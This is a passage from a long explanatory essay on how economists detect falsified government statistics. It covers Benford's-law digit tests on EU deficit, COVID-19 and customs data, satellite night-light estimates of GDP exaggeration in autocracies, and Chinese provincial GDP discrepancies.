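In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the numbers people meet in practice begin with 1 far more often than with 9. The physicist Frank Benford found the same thing again in 1938. Benford's law gives the probability that a number's first digit is $d$:

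$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right), \qquad d = 1, 2, \dots, 9.$$

The nine probabilities are 30.1, 17.6, 12.5, 9.7, 7.9, 6.7, 5.8, 5.1 and 4.6 per cent.

The formula comes from taking base-10 logarithms. Any positive number can be written as a significand, which is at least 1 and less than 10, times a power of ten. For example, 3,022 is 3.022 × 1,000. The exponent of the power of ten is the whole-number part of the number's logarithm, and the logarithm of the significand is the fractional part. A number begins with $d$ when its significand lies between $d$ and $d+1$, so the fractional part of its logarithm lies between $\log_{10} d$ and $\log_{10}(d+1)$. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of numbers that begin with $d$ is the length of that interval, $\log_{10}(d+1) - \log_{10} d$, which equals $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$.

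Benford's law holds whenever the fractional parts of the numbers' base-10 logarithms are spread evenly, and data covering several orders of magnitude tend to spread them that way. Suppose town budgets run from 100,000 euros to 1 billion. On the logarithmic scale they form a hump four units wide, and numbers beginning with 1 occupy the first 30 per cent of each unit. On the rising side of the hump, more towns fall near the upper end of each unit, so there are slightly too few 1s, but this roughly cancels with the slight excess of 1s on the falling side. Adult heights in centimetres span too narrow a range for this, and nearly all of them begin with 1.

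Steady growth has the same effect. A budget that grows by 7 per cent a year takes 10.2 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion, but only 1.6 years to go from 9 billion to 10 billion. Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion takes 34 years, so the figure begins with 1 for 30 per cent of that time and with 9 for 4.6 per cent.

The law therefore suits long lists of amounts in money, not short lists of rates. Growth, inflation and unemployment rates, which AI developers often use, mostly fall within a narrow band, so there is no reason to expect their first digits to follow the law. The five numbers in the table above are also too few to test Greece's deficit, which would require the hundreds of entries underlying them.

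Changing the currency does not affect whether figures follow Benford's law, because multiplying every number by a constant shifts all the logarithms by the same amount and leaves their fractional parts evenly spread. This makes it easier to compare countries, but it also means that a government could cut every entry by 20 per cent and the digits would still follow the law. Cavallo inferred that someone in Argentina had scaled down the final inflation figure in roughly this way.

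### A test on 200 figures

To see how the test works, take 200 invented entries from a government's accounts and count their first digits. The usual measure of distance from the law is the chi-square statistic. For each digit, one takes the difference between the observed count $O_d$ and the expected count $E_d = 200 \times P(d)$, squares it and divides it by the expected count, then adds the nine results:

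$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}.$$

| First digit | Probability, % | Expected | Observed | Difference | Difference² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 60.2 | 44 | −16.2 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 28 | −7.2 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 22 | −3.0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 22 | +2.6 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 22 | +6.2 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 17 | +3.6 | 0.97 |
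| 7 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 15 | +3.4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 14 | +3.8 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 16 | +6.8 | 5.03 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 17.39 |

The statistic is 17.39. The nine counts must add up to 200, so only eight can vary freely, which gives the test eight degrees of freedom. With eight degrees of freedom, the statistic exceeds 15.51 in 5 per cent of samples that follow Benford's law, so these figures fail at the usual 5 per cent level. About one in 38 samples that follow the law would have a value this high by chance.

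Whether the figures fail the test depends heavily on the number of entries. With the same proportions but 100 entries instead of 200, the statistic halves to 8.7 and the figures pass comfortably. With enough entries, even a trivial departure from Benford's law fails. If the share of 1s were 31.1 per cent instead of 30.1, the share of 2s were 16.6 per cent instead of 17.6, and every other digit matched exactly, the statistic would exceed 15.51 at about 17,000 entries.

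### Greece at the bottom of the EU ranking

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, ran this kind of test on the figures behind the deficit criteria that EU states report to Eurostat. Muller (2011), in *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster*, writes that they had about 130 values per country per year for eleven years, including total debt, the government's cash reserves and the pensions of retired civil servants. Greece's digits deviated most from Benford's law and were particularly odd in 2000, the year before it adopted the euro. Harford adds that Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had abnormal digits, while Portugal, Italy and Spain did not.

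The result is impressive, though less so than Muller's title implies. Greece's misreporting was already well known by 2011, so the test confirmed a known case, and some country always comes last in a ranking. Belgium also ranked near the bottom, which casts some doubt on the test because Belgium has had no scandal comparable to Greece's. The result for 2000 also calls for caution. The data cover 27 countries over eleven years, and about 15 of those 297 country-years would fail at the 5 per cent level even if every government were honest and Benford's law suited every table perfectly.

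The test also has limited power with 130 entries. At that size, the invented figures above would score only 11.3 and pass, despite having far too few 1s. It is also unclear why some of Greece's methods would affect first digits. If a ministry leaves a hospital's debts out of the accounts, the remaining entries are still genuine numbers. Digits change when somebody alters or invents entries, but the ranking does not show which entries those were.

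A better design compares two sets of figures from the same government. In *Deficit versus social statistics* (2014), Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues compared deficit data with social security statistics, which EU states have less reason to falsify because they face no fines over them. The social security figures fitted Benford's law considerably better in all but one of the 27 member states. The economists concluded that misreporting of deficits was widespread in Europe.

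Comparing each country's deficit data with its own social security data controls for differences between countries, such as the size of the economy or the currency. It doesn't control for differences between the two kinds of data. Deficit tables have different entries, over a different range, so they might fit Benford's law worse even when honest. The deficit data fit worse in all but one country, which suggests this is the explanation. Governments with low debts and comfortable surpluses had little reason to falsify their figures, so if incentives explained the gap, there should have been more exceptions. Checking whether the gap widens as a country's deficit nears 3 per cent would help to separate the two explanations.

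In *Do Countries Falsify Economic Data Strategically?*, Michalski and Stoltz (2013) studied the balance of payments, the record of a country's trade and financial dealings with the rest of the world. A government that depends on foreign lenders has a motive to make that record look healthy, since bad news may lead them to move their money elsewhere. Michalski and Stoltz grouped countries by economic circumstances and pooled the first digits within each group, rather than testing each country separately. The digits departed from Benford's law in the groups of countries with fixed exchange rates, large net foreign debts, current account deficits, or high exposure to a sudden withdrawal of foreign money.

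Pooling solves the problem of small samples, though it also makes trivial departures from Benford's law easier to detect. Countries in financial trouble also tend to be poor and to have weak statistics offices, which could explain the departures without falsification. Michalski and Stoltz therefore repeated the analysis without sub-Saharan Africa and without countries whose institutions had low ratings, and their main results held. This makes weak capacity a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Because their evidence is about groups, it gives a dataset builder a reason to be somewhat more suspicious of balance of payments data from countries with fixed exchange rates, but it cannot identify which series are false.

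### Honest figures that fail and false ones that pass

In 2010, before the Greek study came out, the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Ben Jann argued in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* that nobody had shown the test to be valid. The test can raise few false alarms and miss few falsified figures only if honest data of the kind being tested reliably follow the law and falsified data reliably don't, and Diekmann and Jann doubted both.

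Italian tax records illustrate how hard it is to infer fraud from a Benford test. In *Data science for assessing possible tax income manipulation*, Ausloos, Cerqueti and Mir (2017) tested the total income that residents of each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities declared from 2007 to 2011, region by region. Three of the twenty regions exceeded the 15.51 threshold on average over the five years: Sardinia at 24.6, Campania at 17.2 and Liguria at 16.9. Sicily scored 6.4 and Calabria 4.5, both well below it, although Italians commonly associate those two regions with hidden income. Chance would produce one failure in twenty regions, and Sardinia's score is unlikely to be due to chance. But a region's digits depend on how its towns vary in size as well as on how honestly people report their income. Ausloos and colleagues warn that failing the test is a reason to look further and does not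 establish fraud.

Rounding alone can make honest figures fail the test. Suppose the true amounts follow the law exactly, but clerks round each one to a single significant figure, so that 1.6 million becomes 2 million. Recorded numbers beginning with 2 then come from true amounts between 1.5 and 2.5 and make up 22 per cent of the total, while the share beginning with 1 falls to 20 per cent. With 200 such entries, the figures would fail more often than not. In tables that use millions of euros, the problem mainly affects entries of only one or two digits, which are more common for small countries. This might partly explain why Latvia is among the abnormal countries, though nobody seems to have checked.

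False data can also be compatible with Benford's law, as Harford notes of the monthly returns reported by Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud. In an earlier study, Diekmann asked volunteers to make up regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable moves with another. The frequency of first digits declined from 1 to 9 much as it does in genuine coefficients, though the later digits fitted the law less well. The first-digit result undermines the assumption in the worked example above that people who invent numbers use every first digit about equally.

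Rauch and colleagues offer the test as a way to decide where auditors should look first, and false alarms do less harm in an audit than in an accusation. That justifies its use by Eurostat, which can send auditors to Athens. The justification is weaker for someone filtering a training set, who usually has no auditors and would end up deleting genuine data.

### COVID-19 case counts

In 2020 many researchers ran Benford tests on the daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Epidemics seemed ideal because early cases grow exponentially and pass through several orders of magnitude in weeks. Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2020), in *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?*, covered 185 countries, using only the period of exponential growth in each. They computed four measures of how well the cumulative counts fitted the law and concluded that about a third of the countries seemed to misreport.

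The figures fit Benford's law better in democracies, in richer countries and in those with higher health spending or wider health coverage, and the relationship was stronger for deaths than for cases. On average, counts of tests and of recovered patients showed no sign of manipulation. The relationship also held for second digits, for samples enlarged with regional data from 50 countries, and for 35 countries' records from the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10.

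Balashov and colleagues criticized studies that tested a single country. Some of these used national counts and others used regional or county counts, and they reached contradictory conclusions about the same government because the result depends so much on sample size. Balashov and colleagues also stressed that their paper was not meant to settle whether any particular government had falsified its data. That caution is hard to reconcile with the claim about a third of the world. It is possible to estimate how many countries falsify data without knowing which ones do, but only if we know how often honest countries fail the test, and nobody knew that for COVID-19 counts.

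Honest countries probably failed the test often, because the 15.51 threshold assumes independent observations and each day's cumulative count includes the whole of the previous day's. If growth slows while a country's total is between 1,000 and 2,000, the series gets a long run of leading 1s that are closer to one observation than to thirty. A lockdown that slows the epidemic between 5,000 and 10,000 cases instead produces too many high digits. Dropping the plateau helps with the most extreme examples, but the remaining daily counts still depend on one another.

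The pattern across countries also has two possible explanations. Balashov and colleagues attribute the poor fit in autocracies and poor countries to governments hiding bad news. But a health ministry with few tests and an unreliable reporting system also produces uneven counts, because backlogs arrive in batches, and such ministries are most common in countries with low incomes and low health spending. The stronger result for deaths fits both explanations, since deaths are more embarrassing for governments and also harder to record where many people die at home. The test cannot separate the two because it measures how far the counts are from the expected pattern, not whether they were raised or lowered. Understating a count can add a leading 1, as when a figure in the low 2,000s is cut to the high 1,900s, or remove one, as when a figure in the 1,000s is cut to the 900s. Later research on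 pandemic deaths relies more on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, which can indicate whether official counts are too low or too high.

### Forgers who know the law

Benford tests are now standard in auditing, so a careful forger will probably prepare for them. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, using customs declarations, where traders may misstate the value of goods. Two of the four work at the European Commission's research centre, which helps look for fraud against the EU budget.

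They model a forger who makes up a value and then replaces its first digit with one drawn at random in the proportions Benford's law predicts. Such data pass the ordinary first-digit test however many entries there are. But the full law also links the first digit to those that follow. Among genuine numbers that begin with 1, the second digit is 0 in 13.8 per cent of cases and 9 in only 7.4 per cent. Among those that begin with 9, all ten second digits are nearly equally common. A forger who picks second digits with equal probability gets each one 10 per cent of the time, whatever the first digit is.

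One of the tests adds up the significands of all the numbers that begin with 1, then of those that begin with 2, and so on up to 9. In data that follow Benford's law, the nine totals are equal on average. Numbers beginning with 1 are common but have small significands, averaging 1.44, while numbers beginning with 9 are rare but average 9.49. Multiplying each average by the probability of that first digit gives 0.434 in both cases. If a forger's numbers that begin with 1 average 1.50 instead, their total is about 4 per cent too high. The difference is hard to see in a few hundred declarations but becomes clearer as they accumulate.

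Barabesi and colleagues derive further tests from the part of the significand after the first digit. No single test works best against every kind of forgery, so they combine them into one with a known false alarm rate. To account for rounding, they compare each trader's score with those of many simulated honest traders who round their values as often as that trader does, rather than with a standard table. This makes the test slightly less sensitive but removes many false alarms. In simulations, the new tests did much better than the existing ones against this forger. On real records from one EU country, they flagged traders who were already under suspicion but whose first digits had looked normal.

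Only some of these improvements apply to official statistics. The method needs exact values and many transactions from each trader across a wide variety of goods. Barabesi and colleagues suggest at least one kind of good for every five transactions. A national accounts table has perhaps a hundred entries a year, each rounded and summed from thousands of unpublished records. A statistics office or an auditor with access to the underlying invoices could apply the tests properly, but would still miss a forger who used a few lines of code to generate every digit of each number from Benford's law. That is easy unless the entries must also agree with other documents, as Barabesi and colleagues argue is often the case for customs forms and balance sheets.

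## GDP growth in autocracies compared with night lights

Digit tests use only a government's own numbers and cannot show whether someone raised or lowered them. Satellite measurements of night lights cover nearly all the inhabited world and are independent of statistics offices. The economist Luis Martinez compared these measurements with reported GDP growth and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

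### What the satellites record

Since the 1970s, US Air Force weather satellites have carried sensors that can detect clouds by moonlight and also record the lights of towns. A digital archive of their data starts in 1992. Each satellite passes over every place on earth between 8.30 and 10 pm local time. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration discard nights with cloud, a bright moon, northern lights or forest fires, and summer evenings when the sun sets late. They average the rest into one image per year. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) reports an average of 39 usable nights a year for each place.

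The image is a grid of squares, each a little under one square kilometre at the equator, and each square has a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63. Brighter squares are also recorded as 63, a limit known as saturation. It affects 1.58 per cent of squares in the Netherlands, 0.58 per cent in the United States and almost none in poor countries. Poor countries often have the opposite problem of squares that register as completely dark, as more than 99 per cent of Mozambique does.

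Sensors also age, and the Air Force changes their sensitivity without recording the setting, so a reading of 20 can represent different levels of brightness in different years. Researchers adjust for this by giving each year its own constant in their models, which removes any shift that affects all countries equally.

Brightness at night is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh's average reading is more than twice Canada's, though Canadians have about 34 times the income per head, because Bangladesh is crowded and most of Canada is empty. Changes in brightness are more useful for tracking growth, since a country's geography stays the same. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP rose by 119 per cent and its average reading by 72 per cent, while North Korea's reading fell by 7 per cent. When the Asian financial crisis cut Indonesia's GDP by 13 per cent in 1998, its lights dimmed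 by 6 per cent.

### From growth in lights to growth in GDP

Henderson and colleagues start from two equations. Let $y$ be a country's true GDP growth, $z$ the growth in its official accounts and $x$ the growth in its lights. Then

$$z = y + \varepsilon_z, \qquad x = \beta y + \varepsilon_x.$$

The first equation treats official growth as true growth plus a random error. In the second, $\beta$ is the elasticity of lights with respect to income, estimated at just over one, and $\varepsilon_x$ is noise. Some of the noise comes from the satellites and some from differences in what is growing, since a new steel mill adds more light than a software firm of the same value.

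Anyone who wants to predict GDP from lights has to run the relationship backwards, as $z = \psi x + e$. If $\beta$ is about one, $\psi$ should apparently be about one too, yet Henderson and colleagues estimate it at roughly 0.3. The reason is the noise in the lights. In large samples, with $\sigma_y^2$ as the variance of true growth and $\sigma_x^2$ as the variance of the noise,

$$\psi = \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta^2 \sigma_y^2}{\beta^2 \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x^2}.$$

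The second fraction is the share of the variation in lights growth that comes from true growth. If $\beta$ is exactly one, a $\psi$ of 0.3 means this share is 30 per cent. When a country's lights grow by 10 per cent, the best guess is then that its GDP grew by 3 per cent, because much of the growth in lights is probably noise.

The formula does not include the variance of the error in official GDP, so errors from careless statistical work scatter the points around the line without changing its slope. Henderson and colleagues checked this by estimating $\psi$ separately for countries with good and bad statistics, and the two estimates were very similar.

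"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" uses night lights to improve on poor national accounts. It estimates true growth as a weighted average of the official figure and the figure predicted from lights, with the weights chosen to minimise the expected error. For countries with weak statistics offices, the weights are roughly equal. If such a country reports growth of 6 per cent while its lights grow by 10 per cent, the growth predicted from lights is 3 per cent and the combined estimate is 4.5 per cent. Some of the paper's estimates differ from the official growth rate by as much as three percentage points a year.

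That procedure assumes that errors in GDP are random. Falsification is systematic error, and one form of it does change the slope.

### Recovering the exaggeration from the slope

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, supposes that governments multiply their true growth by a factor that depends on how autocratic they are. Let $a$ be an autocracy score that is zero for the freest countries, and $s$ the exaggeration per point of the score. Reported growth is then

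$$r = (1 + s a)\, y.$$

Lights predict true growth as $y = \psi x + e$. Substituting this into the equation for reported growth gives

$$r = \psi x + \psi s\,(a x) + (1 + s a)\, e.$$

So a regression of reported growth on lights growth needs an interaction term, the autocracy score multiplied by lights growth. Its coefficient is $\psi s$ and the coefficient on lights growth alone is $\psi$, so dividing the first by the second gives $s$. If governments of every kind report honestly, the interaction coefficient is zero.

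If lights grow by 10 per cent in each of two countries, predicted true growth is 3 per cent in both. One government reports 3 per cent, while the other inflates that figure by 35 per cent and reports 4.05 per cent. A single pair like this proves nothing because the prediction is so rough. But across thousands of observations, the slope of reported growth against lights growth would be 0.3 among the honest governments and 0.405 among those that exaggerate.

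Noise in the night-lights data shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion, so dividing one by the other cancels it. This assumes that the noise is equally important in democracies and autocracies, which is a weak point in the argument.

Martinez used World Bank GDP figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). He analyzed levels of GDP and lights, but gave each country and each year its own constant, which is much the same as comparing growth rates.

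The published interaction coefficient is 0.022. Each extra point on the Freedom House scale therefore goes with an elasticity of GDP to lights that is 0.022 higher. An automated rerun with translated code, *Martinez (2022)*, got 0.0216. The rough size of the exaggeration follows from combining 0.022 with the elasticity of 0.3 from Henderson and colleagues, which stands in here for Martinez's own baseline:

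| Points above the freest rating | Elasticity of reported GDP to lights | Exaggeration of growth, % | Reported growth if the truth is 2% | Reported growth if the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 15 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 29 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 37 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 0.432 | 44 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

Freedom House calls a country "not free" if its average rating is at least 5.5, which is 4.5 points above the freest rating. Martinez's estimate that autocracies overstate GDP growth by 35 per cent corresponds to a rating at the lower end of that range. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a true growth rate of 2 per cent being reported as 2.7 per cent.

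The difference compounds over time. An economy that grows by 5 per cent a year for twenty years ends up 2.65 times its original size. If the government reports 6.75 per cent each year, the official figures put it at 3.69 times and overstate its size by 39 per cent.

Researchers who correct for this get different answers to other questions. In his last working-paper version, Martinez reports that the adjustment affects estimates of foreign aid's effect on income per head. Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024), in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*, argue that false statistics from autocracies have led economists to underestimate the association between economic freedom and prosperity.

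The 35 per cent is relative to the freest countries, so if those also exaggerate a little, the true figure for autocracies is higher. The method also detects only exaggeration that is proportional to growth. Adding two points every year leaves a government's slope unchanged, while reporting 7 per cent every year gives a slope of zero and pulls the estimate down. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (Briviba, Frey and colleagues, 2024) cites research on such smoothing by Russian officials, who kept their reported figures from varying much to avoid standing out.

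An earlier test by Magee and Doces (2015) can detect a constant amount added to reported growth. They asked whether autocracies report higher growth than democracies for the same growth in lights, and found that they do, by about one percentage point a year. Martinez's estimate also comes to about one point when true growth is 3 per cent.

### Whether the gap follows the incentive

A steeper slope in autocracies could have causes other than falsification, so Martinez checked whether the slope is steeper when governments have more to gain from exaggerating growth or can do so more easily.

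Martinez found a larger difference between autocracies and democracies in years of low growth, when an autocrat who claims to deliver prosperity has most to hide. Briviba and colleagues add that his results also show a larger gap in autocracies just before elections. The evidence from low-growth years is somewhat weaker than it looks, because lights may respond slowly to a downturn. Street lamps, for example, stay up in a recession. But a slow response should affect democracies as well, and Martinez's test compares the two.

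The most convincing check uses the World Bank's income threshold for aid. Poor governments that qualify for aid have a reason not to exaggerate their growth, which disappears once they lose eligibility. Martinez found that the steeper slope in autocracies appears only after eligibility ends. A permanent difference between autocracies and democracies, such as climate or how people use electric light, would affect the slope both before and after. Countries that lose eligibility have also become richer and may be building different things, so the check does not exclude every alternative explanation.

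Martinez also split GDP into its components. Outsiders can check a country's exports against its trading partners' customs records, and surveys give some idea of what households spend. For investment and government spending, they mostly have to rely on the government's own information, and Martinez found the steeper slope in these two components. A weak statistics office would probably measure household spending badly too, so this pattern fits falsification better than it fits weak capacity. It could still arise without falsification if autocracies put more of their money into dams and railways, which add to GDP without making a country much brighter at night.

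### Explanations that need no falsification

Economies differ in how much light they produce for the same output, and autocracies and democracies have different kinds of economy. Services are the obvious concern, because a business such as an insurance company adds a lot to GDP but emits little light. But services are a larger share of rich economies, most of which are democracies. If growth in services raised GDP without raising lights, the slope of GDP on lights would be steeper in democracies, and Martinez would have underestimated how much autocracies exaggerate their growth.

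Oil could bias the result the other way. Many oil exporters are autocracies, and a rise in oil output adds to GDP while most of the fuel burns abroad. To address this, Martinez let the slope vary with measures of economic structure and development as well as with the autocracy score, and the difference between autocracies and democracies remained. These controls are only as good as the measures they use, and for the poorest autocracies the measures of economic structure come from the same statistics offices as GDP.

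Another problem is that the formula for $\psi$ gives a steeper slope where true growth varies more, because a larger share of the movement in lights is then real. True growth may well vary more in countries that depend on oil or have coups. If $\beta$ is one, raising $\psi$ from 0.3 to 0.405 takes only a 26 per cent increase in the typical size of swings in growth, for example from 3 points to 3.8. Countries with honest statistics and slightly more volatile growth could therefore produce the whole 35 per cent difference.

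One reply is that Henderson and colleagues found nearly the same slope in countries with good and bad statistics. Countries with bad statistics are mostly poor and have turbulent economies, so such a strong effect of turbulence should have shown up there. Turbulence also can't easily explain the change at the end of aid eligibility, unless growth happens to become more erratic just when the aid stops.

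Light readings saturate at 63, so a city centre already at that level can grow without its reading changing. Recorded lights therefore rise too slowly in rich, densely built countries, which makes their GDP growth look too high by comparison. Since most of these countries are democracies, saturation should mostly make Martinez's estimate too low. The small Gulf monarchies are an exception because they are rich, bright and autocratic.

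The older night-lights series ends in 2013, the last year of Martinez's data, so the change of satellites could not have affected his estimate. It is a problem for anyone who wants to extend his analysis to later years. The newer sensor, VIIRS, has a finer grid and no ceiling at 63, and its readings are not comparable with the old ones. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) joins the two into one series from 1992 to 2023. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on 2013, the only full year with data from both, to predict from the new images what the old sensors would have recorded.

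They also estimated the true brightness of saturated squares and removed blooming, the light that seems to spill from a bright square into its neighbours. Chiovelli and colleagues found that these corrections helped a lot when they compared small areas but made little difference for large ones, so tests on whole countries should be fairly safe from these faults. But the joined series assumes that the relationship between the sensors in 2013 still held ten years later. That is doubtful for cities that have since switched to white LED street lamps, because the newer sensor barely registers blue light.

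*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) proves that the elasticity of output to lights moves towards one as researchers combine small places into larger units. Suppose each town's output rises with the square root of its lights, an elasticity of 0.5. If every town in a country doubles its lights, the country's output rises by 41 per cent. If the number of identical towns doubles instead, the country's lights and output both double, an elasticity of one.

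Fiaschi and colleagues found that output was nearly proportional to lights across small areas of Italy and the United States, and roughly proportional in Brazil. In Indonesia and Kenya the elasticity was well below one, though in Indonesia it rose towards one when they used provinces instead of districts. These elasticities compare places within a country, so they are not directly comparable with the elasticity of 0.3 for growth over time.

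Martinez's separate constant for each country removes the effect of size itself, but not differences in how countries grow. A country that is connecting dark villages to the grid is adding new lit places, while a rich country is mostly brightening old ones, and the first should have an elasticity nearer to one. Autocracies are poorer on average, so this could explain part of their steeper slope without any falsification. The result holds up when the slope can vary with development, which counts against this explanation. Still, this seems the most serious of the measurement problems because it would bias the estimate toward his finding.

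### Which institutions go with larger gaps

Because autocracy is a broad label, later studies have tried to identify which features of a government are associated with a gap between official GDP and night lights. Most measure the gap as the part of reported GDP, or of its growth, that remains after accounting for lights, and then relate it to features of each country.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, studied 132 countries, both democracies and autocracies, from 1992 to 2008. They allowed each country its own elasticity, arguing that latitude, electrification and habits of using light at night differ too much for one number to fit all. In democracies only, an overstatement of growth by 1 per cent was followed by a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of people intending to vote for the government. They found no sign that unpopular governments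 respond by exaggerating growth.

Giving each country its own elasticity rules out many explanations other than manipulation, and their estimates of manipulation are much smaller than Martinez's. But the method can also miss manipulation, because if a government always exaggerates growth by 35 per cent, the method gives that country a higher elasticity and treats it as normal. Their finding about voters is open to a different objection. If an economy does well in ways that lights miss, such as a boom in services, official growth will exceed the prediction and voters will be pleased, even though nobody has falsified anything.

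Briviba and colleagues studied 195 countries from 2013 to 2019 using the newer satellite images. The gap was smaller in countries with more open economies and larger in decentralized ones, where more officials handle the figures and have a stake in them. Countries with more international political ties, such as membership of international organizations, had smaller gaps if they seemed to understate GDP and larger gaps if they seemed to overstate it. The study found no association between the gap and press freedom or the independence of the statistics office.

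The lack of an effect from independence is surprising, because reformers in Greece and Argentina relied on it so much. But legal independence is easier to record than independence in practice, and the two can differ, as the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou in Greece illustrates. The GDP measure is also in current US dollars. If a country's currency loses a fifth of its value, its dollar GDP can drop sharply while its night lights stay the same, so the gap between them changes for reasons unrelated to reporting. Briviba and colleagues say their results are not necessarily causal.

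Prabakaran and Ashyrov, in *Remote sensing the lie* (2026), studied post-Communist countries from 1996 to 2020 using the World Bank's index of control of corruption. An improvement of one standard deviation in the index, which is the typical distance of a country from the average, was associated with a 32 per cent smaller gap between reported GDP and night lights. The pattern was mostly confined to countries outside the European Union.

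Eurostat's supervision of EU members may explain the difference, although Greece evaded it for years when reporting its deficit. Members and non-members also have different kinds of economies. The main post-Communist oil and gas exporters, such as Russia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, are all outside the EU, and the same doubts about oil and light apply to them. Prabakaran and Ashyrov claim only that corruption makes deliberate falsification more likely, not that every gap reflects it.

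### Why the average does not convict a particular country

Chan and colleagues count only a pattern that holds on average across countries and years as evidence of manipulation, not a gap in any single country.

Suppose that honest countries have an average elasticity of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across countries because of differences in industry, climate and habits. Suppose also that exaggerating countries average 0.405 with the same spread. Flagging every country above 0.40 would catch about 52 per cent of the exaggerating countries, but also flag 16 per cent of the honest ones. With 100 honest countries and 50 exaggerating ones, there would be 26 correct flags and 16 false alarms, so more than a third of the flagged countries would be honest. A longer record for each country would not help much, because the differences in industry, climate and habits persist from year to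 year.

The 35 per cent average also gives little information about how exaggeration varies between autocracies. Every autocracy could exaggerate by 35 per cent, or half could exaggerate by 70 per cent while the other half report honestly. In the second case, a dataset builder who divided all autocracies' growth rates by 1.35 would make the honest half too low and leave the other half too high. An honest 4 per cent would become 3.0, while a true 4 per cent reported as 6.8 would become 5.0.

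The estimate is more useful for deciding how much uncertainty to attach to a group of figures and which series to check more closely. Those checks require records from inside the country, such as the tax receipts that researchers have compared with the GDP of Chinese provinces.

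## Chinese provincial GDP, tax records and the national total

Economists can check China's GDP figures more closely than night-light data allow. Until 2019, the provinces calculated their own GDP separately from the national statistics office, and the tax authority keeps records on many of the companies whose output both were counting. Most of this evidence suggests that the provinces heavily overstated their GDP and that the national office removed only part of the overstatement.

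### Why provincial leaders exaggerated

The Communist Party's central leadership appoints provincial leaders and, since the late 1990s, has judged them partly on local economic growth. Hsieh, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, point out that local statistics bureaus were formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), but local governments set their budgets and promoted their staff. Officials who benefited from high growth figures therefore had power over the statisticians who compiled them.

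Exaggeration also has a cost, because provinces share their tax revenue with Beijing. Wei Xiong, an economist who commented on the paper, puts this in a formula. A province collects a share $\tau$ of its true GDP, $Y$, in tax, but owes Beijing a share $\tau_c$ of the GDP it reports, $Y'$. It keeps

$$T = \tau Y - \tau_c Y'.$$

Suppose a province's true GDP is 1,000 billion yuan, it collects 20 per cent of that in tax, and it must send Beijing 10 per cent of the GDP it reports. If it reports honestly, it keeps 100 billion. If it reports a GDP of 1,200 billion, it keeps 80 billion. A leader who expects promotion within a few years may still think the exaggeration worthwhile, since a successor will have to deal with the shortfall.

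In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, admitted that the province had reported false growth data from 2011 to 2014. Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) reported that cities and counties had overstated their fiscal revenue by about 20 per cent, and that some counties had reported more than twice what they collected. Beijing then gave the province less money and demanded more from it. One city's party chief, unnamed in the report, estimated that this cost local taxpayers 1,000 yuan (then $145) each per year and remarked that "bragging is taxable as well". *Liaoning admits to falsifying data* (Wu, 2017) reported that the National Audit Office had found that many people took part over a long period.

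Ning Jizhe, then head of the NBS, replied that the false figures were mostly for fiscal revenue and that the national data were reliable, according to a news report carried by ICBC, a state-owned bank. But Hsieh and colleagues note that Liaoning's GDP figure for 2016 was also about 22 per cent below the one it had published for 2015. Growth calculated from those two figures is about −22 per cent, whereas the official rate for the first nine months of 2016 was −2.2 per cent. Inner Mongolia's published GDP fell by 11 per cent in the same way a year later. Radio Free Asia's *China Exposes Rampant Data Fraud in Provinces* adds that Inner Mongolia cut its industrial output figure for 2016 by 40 per cent, and that the Binhai development zone in Tianjin had overstated its 2016 GDP by about a third.

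Admissions of falsification can also be biased. Xiong notes that they typically came after the previous leaders had fallen in corruption cases, and that the new leaders could win larger transfers from Beijing by making the losses look bad. Liaoning may therefore have exaggerated its figures by less than it said.

### Adding up the provinces

A country's GDP should equal the sum of its regions' GDP. For 2015, the Chinese provinces reported a combined 72.5 trillion yuan, while the National Bureau of Statistics reported 67.7 trillion for the whole country, a gap of 4.8 trillion, or 7 per cent, according to figures in Caixin Global. Hsieh and colleagues, using data downloaded at the end of 2018, found that the gap had usually been about 5 per cent since the mid-2000s.

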